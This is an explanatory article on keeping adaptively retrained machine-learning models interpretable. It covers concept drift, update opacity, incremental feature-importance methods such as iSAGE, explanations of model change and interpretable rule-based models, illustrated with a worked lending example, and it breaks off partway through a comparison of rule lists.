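# Keeping adaptive learning systems interpretable: explanation methods, rule-based designs and human oversight

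## What adaptive learning systems are and what there is to explain

An adaptive learning system is software whose machine-learned model keeps changing after release. The model turns an input into an output, such as a loan application into a yes or a no, or a patient's record into a risk of heart disease. Developers build it by fitting it to past examples. If the fitting stops at release, the model stays the same from then on. In an adaptive system, the developers refit the model from time to time, or the software adjusts it as new cases come in. Each such change is called an update.

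Updating a model can keep it accurate as conditions change, but it also makes the model harder to understand. Stefanowski (2026) points out in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* that most methods for explaining a model's outputs assume that the model and its data stay fixed. Once the model changes, an explanation that was correct before may no longer be, and the same input may get a new answer that nobody can explain.

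A hypothetical lender illustrates the difficulty. It scores applicants on income (in tens of thousands a year) and tenure (years with the same employer), and approves anyone who reaches 10 points. Version 1 of its model computes the score as 3 × income + 1 × tenure. After an update, version 2 computes it as 4 × income + 0.2 × tenure. One applicant has an income of 2 and a tenure of 5.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
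|---|---|---|
| Points from income | 3 × 2 = 6 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Points from tenure | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 |
| Total | 11 | 9 |
| Decision | approve | refuse |

Nothing about the applicant is different. The model is.

In schools and colleges, "adaptive learning system" usually refers instead to teaching software that adjusts to the pupil, for instance by setting harder exercises after a run of right answers. Such software may or may not contain a model that changes. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) makes the relevant distinction for medicine. It defines a dynamic model as one that updates over calendar time as data on new people arrive, not one that revises its prediction for a person as more data on that person come in. A tutoring program that raises its estimate of a pupil's grasp of fractions after each answer may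 be applying a fixed model to a growing record. If the publisher refits the program every summer on the logs of all its pupils, the model itself changes, and a pupil who gives exactly the same answers as a pupil did last year may get a different lesson.

### How models come to change

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) follows Jenkins and colleagues in sorting updating practice into three frameworks. In conventional updating, developers don't monitor performance systematically. They occasionally collect fresh data and refit the model as a one-off job, after a user complains or an audit finds a problem. EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of heart surgery, soon went out of date because surgical outcomes were improving quickly, yet its successor appeared only in 2012, some 13 years after the original. QRISK, which predicts cardiovascular disease, does better with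 a yearly refit, though Jenkins and colleagues note that a model updated on a fixed schedule can still go wrong between updates.

Dynamic updating adds continuous monitoring. The team tracks accuracy, looks for shifts in the data and checks for bias all the time, but each retraining remains a separate event that somebody decides on. In continuous updating the monitoring feeds straight back into the model, and a steady flow of new data serves to improve it as well as to repair it. (The labels are a trap. Jenkins and colleagues use "dynamic" for models that update continually, so it is safer to speak of occasional retraining, monitored retraining and continuous learning.)

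Online learning is the extreme form of continuous learning, in which the model changes after every case. It is rarer than the research literature would suggest. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, argue that it is seldom feasible, because the model can learn from a case only once the right answer is known. A weather forecaster can check tomorrow's forecast within a day, but a lender waits months or years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never finds out about the people it refused. There is also usually little need to update so often, because one more example adds very little once the model has learned from a thousand. Read and Žliobaitė also think online learning is dangerous where people can interfere with the data. They cite a chatbot that Microsoft shut down within hours of launch, after it had picked up abusive language from its users.

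How often a model changes affects what people can explain about it. Occasional or monitored retraining produces an old and a new version that a person can compare. A model that learns from each case goes through many versions, most of which nobody ever examines. Jenkins and colleagues point out that each of these versions can be tested on only one new case before the next version replaces it. They conclude that one has to validate the updating system rather than the individual versions it produces.

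### Concept drift

A model is usually updated because the data have changed. The model predicts an outcome y (whether the borrower repays) from inputs x (income and tenure). Pₜ(x, y) is the probability of meeting a case with inputs x and outcome y at time t. Concept drift is a change in this distribution between two times s and t, so that Pₛ(x, y) ≠ Pₜ(x, y).

The distribution splits into two factors, P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x). P(x) describes which cases turn up, and P(y | x) describes how likely each outcome is for a given kind of case. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a change in each. A system that learned to detect cars from pictures taken on sunny days is then used in rain and snow. P(x) has changed, but P(y | x) has not, because a car is still a car. When a patient takes a drug for a long time and grows resistant to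 it, the same dose has a different effect, so P(y | x) has changed. Researchers call a change in P(x) virtual drift, or covariate shift, and a change in P(y | x) real drift.

For the lender, virtual drift might come from a new branch near a university, which brings in applicants with short job tenures who repay as reliably as such applicants did before. Real drift might come from layoffs at the town's old employers, after which five years in a job no longer make a sixth year likely. The lender could spot the students from their application forms, but it would learn about the layoffs much later, when loans went bad, because detecting real drift typically requires known outcomes (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026, *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*).

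Terminology for drift varies across the literature. Pelosi, Cacciagrano and Piangerelli (2025), in *Explainability and Interpretability in Concept and Data Drift*, use "concept drift" only for changes in P(y | x) and call the other kind data drift. Read and Žliobaitė define real drift by P(x | y) rather than P(y | x). *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) includes a table of competing terms. Most commonly, "concept drift" means any change in P(x, y).

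Drift also varies in its timing. In sudden drift, one pattern replaces another all at once, as when a factory closes. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist for a while, with more and more cases coming from the new one. Cerqueira and colleagues distinguish this from incremental drift, in which a single pattern changes continuously. In recurring drift, an earlier pattern comes back. Read and Žliobaitė argue, and it seems right, that a change everyone can foresee is not drift. Summers are hot every year, for example, and a model that takes the month as an input already allows for that. Recurring drift then includes only patterns that return at unpredictable times, such as those seen in recessions.

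A model sometimes changes because the world did (drift), but the update alone does not establish this. Barboza and colleagues stress that a change in P(x, y) does not show which part of the underlying process has changed. Suppose that severely ill patients are more likely to get a certain treatment and less likely to recover, and that nobody has recorded severity. If the share of severe cases changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes too, even though the treatment works as before. A model refitted on those data may give treatment a different weight, but it would be wrong to explain the update by saying that the treatment had become less effective.

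*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describes the link between real drift and a model's errors as vague and heavily dependent on the type of model, and Read and Žliobaitė note that errors may fall while the data drift. Models can also change without any drift. Hatherley reports that presenting the same training examples in a different order can produce a substantially different model, and that adding new data sometimes lowers accuracy.

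### Three questions about one refusal

The refused applicant could be asking for any of three things.

One question is why the model gives this output now. Income added 8 points and tenure 1, so the total is one short of 10. Specialists call this a local explanation because it concerns a single case. Another question is what the model does overall, which a global explanation answers: in version 2, one unit of income adds as many points as twenty years of tenure. Pelosi and colleagues warn that neither kind can replace the other, since a global summary may hide how the model treats a minority of cases, and a local explanation doesn't cover the model's behaviour in other cases.

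The remaining question is what changed between the versions. For this applicant, the update added two points for income and subtracted four for tenure, lowering the total from 11 to 9. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues argue that when a model changes, explaining only the difference, building on what the user already understands, is more efficient than explaining each version from scratch. According to Stefanowski, far more research has gone into detecting change than into explaining it. Hatherley argues that standard explanation methods miss such changes because they deal with one version at a time.

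Even a perfect account of how the model changed can show that tenure lost weight without explaining why the training data led the model to give it less. Jobs in the area may really have become less secure, or a clerk may have mislabelled a batch of loans. Either could produce the same version 2, and the applicant has good reason to care which is true.

### Update opacity

Hatherley calls the failure to answer the question about change "update opacity". It occurs when a model returns y for an input x, an earlier version returned z for the same input, and experts who inspect the model cannot, in general, say why the output changed. Hatherley treats this as a variety of inference opacity, the inability to say why a model gets from x to y at all, extended to changes over time. A loan officer may understand version 2 completely and still be unable to explain why the decision changed to a refusal,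 because nobody kept version 1.

A later paper, *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026), both relaxes and widens the definition. To "say why", the user no longer needs a complete account of the mechanism, but must be able to identify the main basis of the difference, communicate it and act on it. On this reading, update opacity depends on the user as much as on the model, and it can arise in several ways. The information may not exist because the lender has deleted version 1. The data team may have it when the branch does not. Or the officer may have it in a forty-page technical note but no time to read it while customers are waiting. None of these obstacles comes from the complexity of the model, which here is two multiplications and a sum.

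The wider definition of an update includes changes to data processing, thresholds or the user interface, which can alter outputs, or what they mean to a user, as surely as retraining can. If the lender kept version 1 and raised its cut-off from 10 to 12, the applicant with 11 points would get the same refusal even though the formula had not changed.

Doctors also change their minds, and clinical guidelines change every few years for reasons that many of their users never learn. Hatherley accepts this comparison up to a point, recalling the confusion among health workers when advice on protective equipment kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic, but replies that a human expert can answer questions about the change and that a model's advice may reach millions of cases at once. The first point is stronger, because the committee behind a guideline can explain why it changed, while there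 may be nobody who can do so for a retrained model.

Everything so far concerns one system that changes over time. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022) call this diachronic evolution in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, and distinguish it from synchronic variation, the divergence between copies of a system at different sites. If two hospitals install the same diagnostic program and each copy keeps learning from local patients, a doctor who works at both may enter identical findings on the same day and get different diagnoses. The lender would have this problem if one branch ran version 1 and another version 2. Hospitals could prevent the divergence by federated learning, in which the sites jointly train one shared model while each keeps its own data. Hatherley and Sparrow caution that this can cost more than some hospitals can afford, and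 that a shared model may serve some groups of patients worse than a local one would.

### Change of form and change of behaviour

A model can change in form without changing in behaviour. If the lender doubles every number in version 1, the score becomes 6 × income + 2 × tenure and the cut-off becomes 20, but every decision stays the same. Decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no tests that a program learns from data, can be completely rearranged and still sort every case as before. A small edit can also change many decisions. Raising the cut-off by half a point reverses the decision for everyone who scored just above the old one.

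For behaviour there is a simple measure, the expected disagreement between two versions h₁ and h₂:

Δ(h₁, h₂) = E[d(h₁(x), h₂(x))]

The term d is 1 if the two versions decide a case differently and 0 if they agree, and E is the average over cases, weighted by how often each occurs. With yes-or-no decisions, Δ is the probability that a randomly drawn case gets a different answer after the update. For numerical outputs, d can be the size of the difference between the two outputs. Δ between version 1 and the doubled formula is zero.

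Suppose the lender's applicants have incomes of 1, 2, 3 or 4 and tenures from 0 to 9, with all forty combinations equally common. Version 1 approves 28 combinations and version 2 approves 20. They disagree on ten, so Δ is 0.25. Version 2 rejects nine of those ten and approves only the one with an income of 3 and a tenure of 0, which version 1 rejected.

The share of decisions that the update changes depends on the applicants as well as the formulas. At a branch where everyone has an income of 3 or 4, the same update changes one decision in twenty, but among applicants with an income of 2, it changes six in ten. The average change can therefore be small even when nearly all of it falls on one group. Estimating this share doesn't require loan outcomes, though it also doesn't show which version is right. A lender that has kept the old version can run both on recent applications and have an estimate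 on the day of the update, years before it knows which loans were sound.

### Four answers

People who build and study these systems disagree about what to do. Some would let the model be as complex as it needs to be for accuracy and explain it by varying its inputs and observing its outputs. Others would build the model, or at least the part that governs its decisions, from rules or scores short enough to read, so that each update is a visible edit. A third group would give people the power to approve, correct or reverse each change. A fourth would test every version thoroughly and rely on those that pass, whether or not anyone can explain them.

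## The case for explaining a changing model from outside

Developers who explain a model from outside can use whichever learner predicts best. They run a separate program, an explainer, that keeps probing the model as it changes. Specialists call its results post-hoc explanations because the explainer plays no part in building the model.

The first reason to explain a model from outside is to keep its accuracy. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023) observe in *iSAGE* that the best-performing models are often opaque. An adaptive random forest, for instance, combines the votes of many decision trees and replaces outdated branches. A person can follow one small tree but not the combined vote of dozens. If the forest predicts repayment better than a readable model, a lender that gives up the forest will refuse more people who would have repaid.

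An outside explainer also works with any model that can be run. The lender could switch from its two-term formula to a forest, and later to a neural network, and still track the importance of tenure on one continuous chart.

Accuracy may even improve the explanation. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) proves that, under some technical conditions, the error in SAGE, a popular importance score explained below, depends mainly on the model's excess risk, which is how much worse it predicts than the best possible model. Anyone who wants to learn from a model which facts about borrowers really matter should therefore prefer an accurate one. But an applicant who asks why a lender refused her needs an explanation of the model that lender actually used, even if it predicts poorly.

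### From shuffling to Shapley values

The simplest importance score comes from shuffling. One takes a single input, say tenure, and shuffles its values among the applicants, so that each is paired with somebody else's tenure. If the model's predictions get much worse, tenure was important. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, define this permutation feature importance, in essence, as

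φ(j) = E[loss with input j shuffled] − E[loss],

where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is and E is the average over cases.

Suppose the lender's forty combinations of income and tenure are equally common, and borrowers repay exactly when version 1 would approve them, so that version 1 makes no errors. In a large pool of applicants, shuffling tenure makes it wrong in 27% of cases and shuffling income makes it wrong in 30%, so the importance scores are 0.27 for tenure and 0.30 for income. Then suppose that, after the layoffs, repayment follows version 2 instead. Version 2 approves everyone with an income of 3 or 4 and nobody else, since even nine years of tenure add only 1.8 points. Shuffling tenure now causes no errors, while shuffling income makes half the decisions wrong, so the scores become 0 for tenure and 0.50 for income.

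Permutation importance can underrate inputs that overlap, because it removes one input at a time and leaves the others in place. If two inputs carry much the same information, removing either one often has little effect on the model's performance, so both look unimportant. The scores also don't sum to a meaningful total, so version 1's sum of 0.57 isn't a share of anything.

SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, deals with both problems. It asks how much the inputs together reduce the model's loss and divides that gain among them. To find out what the model could do with only some of its inputs, one fills in the hidden ones with values from other cases and averages the resulting predictions. For version 1, with an approval counted as 1, a refusal as 0 and the squared error as the loss, the results are:

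| Inputs the model can use | Average loss | Gain over using none |
|---|---|---|
| None (always predict the average, 0.7) | 0.210 | 0 |
| Income | 0.135 | 0.075 |
| Tenure | 0.150 | 0.060 |
| Both | 0 | 0.210 |

How much credit income deserves depends on when it joins. If it comes first, it adds 0.075. If it joins after tenure, it adds 0.210 − 0.060 = 0.150. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is the average over all orders of joining, which gives income 0.1125 and tenure 0.0975. These sum to the full gain of 0.21. With d inputs in a set D, and ν(S) for the gain from a subset S, the general formula is

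φ(i) = Σ (1/d) · C(d−1, |S|)⁻¹ · [ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S)],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that leave out i, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of such subsets of the same size as S.

SHAP divides a single output in the same way. Its contributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction for one case and its average prediction, according to *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025). A SAGE value is the average of the SHAP values computed on the loss for each case, according to *XAI2CSI* (2026).

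### Why recalculating is not enough

An exact Shapley calculation needs every subset of the inputs. With 29 inputs there are more than 500 million subsets, so practical methods sample random orders of the inputs instead. Even with sampling, a changing model is harder to explain because the calculation has to be repeated. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Change in Models and Data with Global Feature Importance and Effects*, point out that a fresh calculation at time t averages over all the cases so far. Repeating it after every case takes 1 + 2 + … + t terms. For a stream of 45,000 cases, that is about a billion terms, each of which requires several runs of the model. It also requires storing the whole stream.

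The obvious way to reduce the work is to use a sliding window, which keeps only the latest cases, perhaps a thousand, and recalculates from those. A short window gives erratic scores because it contains so few cases, and a long one contains cases from before the last change. Two hundred cases after the layoffs in the lender example, a window of a thousand would still hold 800 old ones, and the calculation would run the new model on all of them. Version 2 gets a quarter of the old cases wrong, so its importance scores would partly reflect how it performs under conditions that no longer hold.

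### One case at a time

Incremental SAGE, or iSAGE, spreads the calculation over the stream. For each new case it does a small piece of work and blends the result into a running score:

1. The model makes its prediction. Once the true outcome arrives, the explainer computes the loss of a prediction that uses no inputs, namely a running average of the model's recent predictions.
2. The explainer draws a random order of the inputs.
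3. It reveals the inputs one by one in that order. For those still hidden, it borrows values from earlier cases, runs the model on several such mixtures and averages the predictions. The fall in loss when input i appears is Δₜ(i).
4. It updates the running score: φₜ(i) = (1 − α) φₜ₋₁(i) + α Δₜ(i), where α is a small number that the user chooses.
5. Only then does the model learn from the case.

Version 1 approves the applicant with an income of 2 and a tenure of 5, who repays. The prediction without inputs is 0.7, so the starting loss is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If the random order puts tenure first, version 1 sees a tenure of 5 with borrowed incomes and approves three times in four. The averaged prediction rises to 0.75 and the loss falls to 0.0625, so tenure gets credit for the difference of 0.0275. Revealing the income brings the loss to zero, so income gets credit for the remaining 0.0625.

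If income had come first, the averaged prediction would have dropped to 0.6 and the loss would have risen to 0.16. Income would then get −0.07 and tenure 0.16. A measurement from one case in one order is therefore very noisy, though right on average, so the method needs smoothing.

The next table shows how the running score for tenure changes over two such cases. The score starts at the correct value of 0.0975 and receives 0.16 from the first case and 0.0275 from the second.

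| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
| After Δ = 0.16 | 0.1038 | 0.0981 |
| After Δ = 0.0275 | 0.0961 | 0.0974 |
| Cases needed to shed 90% of an outdated score | 22 | 230 |

The model did not change between those two cases, so all the movement is noise, and the smaller α suppresses most of it. But no setting both suppresses noise and follows real changes quickly. In the bottom row, where version 2 replaces version 1 and the true importance of tenure drops to zero, the score with α = 0.01 takes ten times as long to follow. Fumagalli and colleagues found values from 0.001 (conservative) to 0.01 (reactive) reasonable in their experiments with permutation importance. By their rule for converting α into a window of N cases, α = 2/(N + 1), those settings correspond to roughly 2,000 and 200 cases.

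The borrowed values come from a reservoir, a store of fixed size in which each new case replaces a randomly chosen old one. In a reservoir of 100, a case has about a 37% chance of remaining after the next hundred arrivals and less than a 1% chance after five hundred. The store therefore favours recent cases but has no fixed cut-off for older ones. Fumagalli and colleagues tested the effect of favouring recent cases by swapping the values of the most important input in an electricity dataset with those of another input partway through. After the swap, importance scores calculated with values drawn evenly from the whole past did not match a reference calculation, while scores calculated with values drawn more from recent cases did.

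If the explainer borrows hidden values without regard to the visible ones, known as the interventional approach, it may create people who couldn't exist. The observational approach keeps the combinations realistic, here by using small decision trees. Muschalik and colleagues compare the two on artificial loan applications in which anyone with a salary above 75,000 earns no commission. The correct decision depended only on age and salary, but the forest had also learned to use commission. The interventional approach gave commission a substantial score, while the observational approach gave it almost none because salary already supplied the information. Muschalik and colleagues leave the choice to the user. For someone checking what an update has done, the interventional score looks more useful, since it reveals that the model has come to use an input it didn't need.

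The first step of iSAGE needs the true outcome of each case, so the method is much better suited to an electricity market, where the price is soon known, than to a lender that waits years for its loans to mature.

### What the experiments found

The electricity data provide the best example of the method's use. They contain 45,312 records from the market in New South Wales, used to predict whether the price will rise or fall. One of the eight inputs, *vicprice*, is zero for about the first 20,000 records and has real values after that. Muschalik and colleagues trained an adaptive random forest on the stream and ran iSAGE beside it. The importance scores showed that the forest had started to use the new input. A plot of accuracy alone would have hidden this, and the input column would have shown only that the zeros had stopped.

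They also simulated a water network with 29 pressure sensors, two of which failed at different times. The model was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its inputs and then tries to reconstruct them. It learned from each new set of readings. iSAGE divided the reconstruction error among the sensors, and after a fault the broken sensor stood out clearly. The researchers present this as an illustration, not a comparison with other ways of finding a broken sensor.

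The most informative test compares iSAGE with sliding windows where the right answer is available. Muschalik and colleagues trained six forests on six different rules for granting artificial loans, calculated the SAGE values of each in advance, and then switched between forests at random moments. They repeated this 20 times at each of three rates of change. With windows of 1,000 cases and a matching α, the mean squared errors were:

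| Average time between switches | iSAGE | Window, same computing | Window, 20 times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 cases | 0.038 | 0.462 | 0.420 |
| 5,000 cases | 0.027 | 0.399 | 0.320 |
| 10,000 cases | 0.013 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

Twenty times as much computing barely helped the windows, because recalculating more often doesn't remove their old data. In some runs a window reached the new values sooner than iSAGE, but its errors during the change were much larger.

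Each forest in this test had to stay fixed until the next one replaced it, because finding the correct SAGE values of a model that changes with every case would take too much computation. The comparison therefore measures recovery from sudden switches between finished models, and provides little evidence about a model that learns continuously.

The support for using these scores under drift is experimental, because the proofs don't cover it. Muschalik and colleagues prove that iSAGE converges to the true SAGE values and that its variance shrinks with α, but only for a fixed model and a stable source of data. They explain that a theory of the changing case would need strong assumptions. Fumagalli and colleagues get somewhat further with permutation importance. They show that if all the versions of the model so far have stayed close to the current one, the bias is no larger than the distance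 between them plus a term that shrinks over time. Their proof still requires stable data, and the guarantee is weak when the model has changed a lot.

An importance score also doesn't show the direction of an input's effect, such as whether long tenure raises or lowers the prediction. A partial dependence plot shows this by setting one input to a series of values for everybody and plotting the average prediction at each. *Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial IoT Data Streams* (2025) applies an incremental version to factory data. It evaluates each input at 20 points, which move as the input's range changes, and smooths the curves the same way iSAGE smooths its scores.

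### Explaining only the difference

Users have to spot changes themselves on a continuous chart of feature importance. Before iSAGE, the same research group built a method that produces an explanation only when there is a change worth reporting, and explains only that change.

The method keeps a reference version of the model. A drift detector called ADWIN keeps a window of recent predictions, each marked right or wrong, and raises an alarm when accuracy in the newer part differs from accuracy in the older part by more than chance would explain. The program then collects a fixed number of new cases and measures how often the current model disagrees with the reference version, which is the expected disagreement Δ from the previous section. If Δ exceeds a threshold τ, the program reports Δ and the change in each input's permutation importance to the user, and the current model becomes the new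 reference. The lender's report would show a disagreement of 0.25, with the importance of income up by 0.20 and the importance of tenure down by 0.27.

The researchers tried this on a toy stream of objects with a size, a colour and a shape. At first the model had to pick out small red objects, and after 1,250 cases it had to pick out medium and large ones. The two rules disagree on 21 of the 27 possible objects, a proportion of 0.778. Over a hundred runs with each of three kinds of learner, the average measured disagreement was 0.779. In an example report for one of the learners, size had gained importance and colour had lost all of it. ADWIN sometimes raised an alarm when nothing had changed, but the threshold filtered out these false alarms.

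In a harder test on artificial loan applications, the rule for granting loans switched from using age and salary to using age and education. The report correctly showed education replacing salary, but it also showed age becoming more important, although its role in the rule hadn't changed. The researchers advise caution with such differences unless the model is accurate.

Both of the method's filters can hide important changes. With τ at 0.3, as in the toy experiment, the method would not have reported the lender's update, which had a disagreement of 0.25 but changed the decision for six in ten applicants with an income of 2. The electricity stream shows that a model can come to depend on a new input without any visible change in accuracy, so the accuracy alarm can miss this kind of change. Fumagalli and colleagues add that these reports arrive only after a delay, which was one reason for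 developing scores available at any moment.

Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, take a more direct route. They explain the same case under both versions and subtract, so that Δφ(x) = φ_B(x) − φ_A(x). For the refused applicant, SHAP values measured against the average applicant (income 2.5, tenure 4.5) give:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the average applicant | 12 | 10.9 | −1.1 |
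| Contribution of income | −1.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Contribution of tenure | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Applicant's score | 11 | 9 | −2 |

Both this account and the earlier one, in which the update added two points for income and subtracted four for tenure, are correct. They use different baselines, zero in the earlier account and the average applicant in this one. Both give a net loss of two points, but they differ on whether the new treatment of income helped or hurt the applicant. A letter to her would have to state which baseline it used.

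Hemmat and Fatemi want to use such differences to separate harmless updates from risky ones. When they changed the mathematical form of a classifier for breast cancer data, the changes in attribution followed the changes in behaviour almost perfectly, with a score of about 0.998 on their measure of coupling.

One can also compare rules instead of numbers. *ReasonX* (2026) simulates retraining with two small decision trees that learn to predict income from two halves of the same census data. The program intersects the rules that explain each tree's answer and isolates a narrow band of capital gains, between 5,095.5 and 5,119, where the two explanations differ. Someone in that band could then learn exactly where the boundary moved.

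### Explanations that go out of date

The lender may have given thousands of customers an explanation of their score. After an update, it would like to know which of those explanations are now wrong, without recalculating them all.

Haug, Braun and colleagues (2022), in *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams*, found a shortcut. SHAP and many similar methods have a property called local accuracy, which means that the output equals a baseline plus the contributions of the inputs:

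fₜ(x) = φₜ⁰ + Σⱼ φₜʲ(x).

If an update changes the output for a case, the baseline or at least one contribution must have changed. One can therefore track the output minus the baseline, which takes little computation, and recompute the contributions only when this difference changes. For the refused applicant, the difference went from 11 − 12 = −1 to 9 − 10.9 = −1.9, so her old explanation no longer holds. The check can miss changes that cancel out. If income's contribution had risen by a point and tenure's had fallen by a point, the total would have stayed the same while the explanation became wrong.

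Checking every customer after every update would still take a lot of computation, so their program, CDLEEDS, groups similar cases into clusters and tests each cluster for a significant shift between older and newer results. It splits clusters that become too varied and removes those that stop receiving cases. In an experiment with 100 cases from each of four datasets, Haug and colleagues recalculated SHAP values only when CDLEEDS detected a local change or moved a case to a new cluster. This avoided between 56% and 96% of the recalculations. The average deviation from the true values ranged from 0.10 to 0.45, while individual contributions could reach 17 or more. They used logistic regression, a simple model, because its SHAP values are quick to compute, which let them check the results. Skipping recalculations would save more computation with a complex model, but the accuracy of the results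 is less certain there.

Later work also saves computation, but in other ways. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025) switches between two importance measures for an adaptive random forest. While the data are stable, it uses a score that can be computed quickly from the structure of the trees. When a statistical test detects drift, it uses SHAP, which takes more computation, because the quicker score is often misleading until the trees have adapted.

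*AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that schedules explanations for engineers who monitor data centres. The program computes a fresh explanation when the anomaly score departs from its recent trend, when the inputs drift or when the last explanation gets too old. Otherwise it displays the last one, labelled as old. On simulated data, it computed a fresh explanation at 8.1% of steps for temperature and 4.6% for power. On real server data from three machines, it produced a fresh explanation during every anomaly, while the same number of evenly spaced explanations coincided with 83% of them. On a second dataset, the figures were 75% and 53%.

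However, the anomaly detector in that study doesn't learn after release. The explanations account for changes in its score as new readings come in. DeltaSHAP, a 2025 method that *Closed-Form Predicate-Level Shapley Attribution for Sliding-Window Aggregates* (2026) lists alongside iSAGE, likewise explains changes in predictions over time, for instance during patient monitoring. It can show a nurse why a patient's risk has risen since morning, but not why the same readings now produce a higher risk than they did last month.

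Advice goes out of date too. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to an input that would have changed the output. Suppose version 1 refuses an applicant with an income of 2 and a tenure of 3, who is one point short. The explanation might be that one more year in the job would have been enough. If she stays the year and applies again after the update, she scores 8.8 points under version 2 and is refused again. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) compares a way of adjusting stored counterfactuals as the model learns with leaving them frozen, using simulated streams with gradual drift. An adjusted counterfactual would keep the lender's records correct, but the applicant has already stayed the extra year, and only a promise to honour the old advice would help her.

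### Systems that learn by trial and error

Some adaptive systems don't predict outcomes that someone can later check. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, receives rewards or penalties, and learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The policy is often a neural network. Importance scores based on prediction errors can't be applied directly, because there is no correct answer to compare with each action.

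Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, use counterfactuals instead. Their software library, EARL, takes a situation in which the agent chose one action and finds a similar situation in which it would have chosen another. They demonstrate it on a five-station simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. At each step the agent receives 38 facts about the weather, the day and the stations, and moves up to ten bikes from one station to another. It incurs a heavy penalty for each missing bike and a tiny one for each bike it moves.

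EARL offers four ways to find a counterfactual. One trains a generative neural network on records of the agent's behaviour and uses it to produce altered situations. The other three search through situations the agent could reach, using a tree search from the present, an evolutionary search through possible futures, or an evolutionary search through alternative pasts. The last can show, for example, what would have had to happen earlier for the agent to leave station 2 alone.

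Gajcin and colleagues tested all four methods on 100 situations in which the choice of action mattered most. Each method found a counterfactual for 99 of them. The generative network took about 14 hours to train and then produced each counterfactual in under a millisecond, but 18% of its counterfactuals were impossible, such as a station holding more bikes than it had room for. The search methods produced only possible counterfactuals and took 35 to 191 seconds for each. They also need a simulator that one can reset to any earlier moment, which a real city doesn't provide.

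These explanations concern a policy that has finished training. They can show that the agent would have left station 2 alone if the station had held fewer bikes, but not that the agent left it alone last month and has since learned to act differently. Explaining that change would require keeping the earlier policy and comparing what both policies do in the same situation, which Gajcin and colleagues don't attempt. Further learning would also make the fastest of the four methods outdated. Its generative network learns which situations go with which of the agent's actions, so after the policy changes, the network, which took 14 hours to train, would still describe the old policy.

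## The case for models people can read directly

A model that people can read directly needs no separate explainer, which can become outdated as the model changes. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, and her argument applies even to a model that never changes.

### Why an explanation falls short of the model

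Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates a black box, which is a model that is either too complicated for anyone to follow or kept secret by its owner. If the imitation matched the black box in every case, no one would need the black box. If it matches only 90% of the time, one person in ten gets a wrong explanation, and all ten have reason to doubt theirs because they can't tell which one is wrong.

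Rudin would not be satisfied even if an imitation matched a model's outputs perfectly, because the imitation can reach the same answers in a different way. One example involves COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether police will arrest a defendant again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a formula that uses race can reproduce the scores of a model that doesn't.

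This argument works best against explanations that imitate a model, which SAGE and its relatives don't do. A SAGE value of 0.0975 for tenure correctly describes version 1 of the lender's model. So does the advice that one more year in the job would have been enough. Rudin would rather people called many such results summaries or trends. Her remaining objection is that a summary leaves things out, and its reader can't tell whether the omissions matter. COMPAS, for instance, doesn't use the seriousness of the current crime. A judge who could read the model would see this and allow for it, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. COMPAS also takes more than 130 entries per defendant. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of the forms contain a mistake.

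Her alternative for this task has three rules. Predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20. Otherwise, predict one if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences. Otherwise, predict one if the person has more than three. For everybody else, predict none. A program called CORELS learned this list from Florida data, on which Rudin reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

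(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of a rule. At λ = 0.01, a rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place.

Rudin argues that such a short list can work because a finite dataset usually leaves a large set of models that predict about equally well. She calls this the Rashomon set, and a large and varied set probably includes a simple model. She offers this as a theory, but it fits her experience. For example, in a 2018 credit-scoring contest whose organizers asked for black boxes with explanations, a readable model did just as well.

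She grants that readable models take more expertise and computing to build, and that companies earn less from a formula anyone can copy. As a remedy, she suggests a rule that would bar anyone from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally good readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal so that the deployer must show that no such model exists. The deployer of an adaptive system would need to renew that proof, because a readable model that performs worse than the black box on this year's data may match it on next year's.

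### An update as an edit

A readable model also lets people see each update as an edit to the model. The lender's two formulas can be rewritten as rule lists that give the same decisions for all forty combinations of income and tenure. The program goes down the list and applies the first rule that fits.

| Rule | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income at least 4: approve | Dropped (rule 2 now covers it) |
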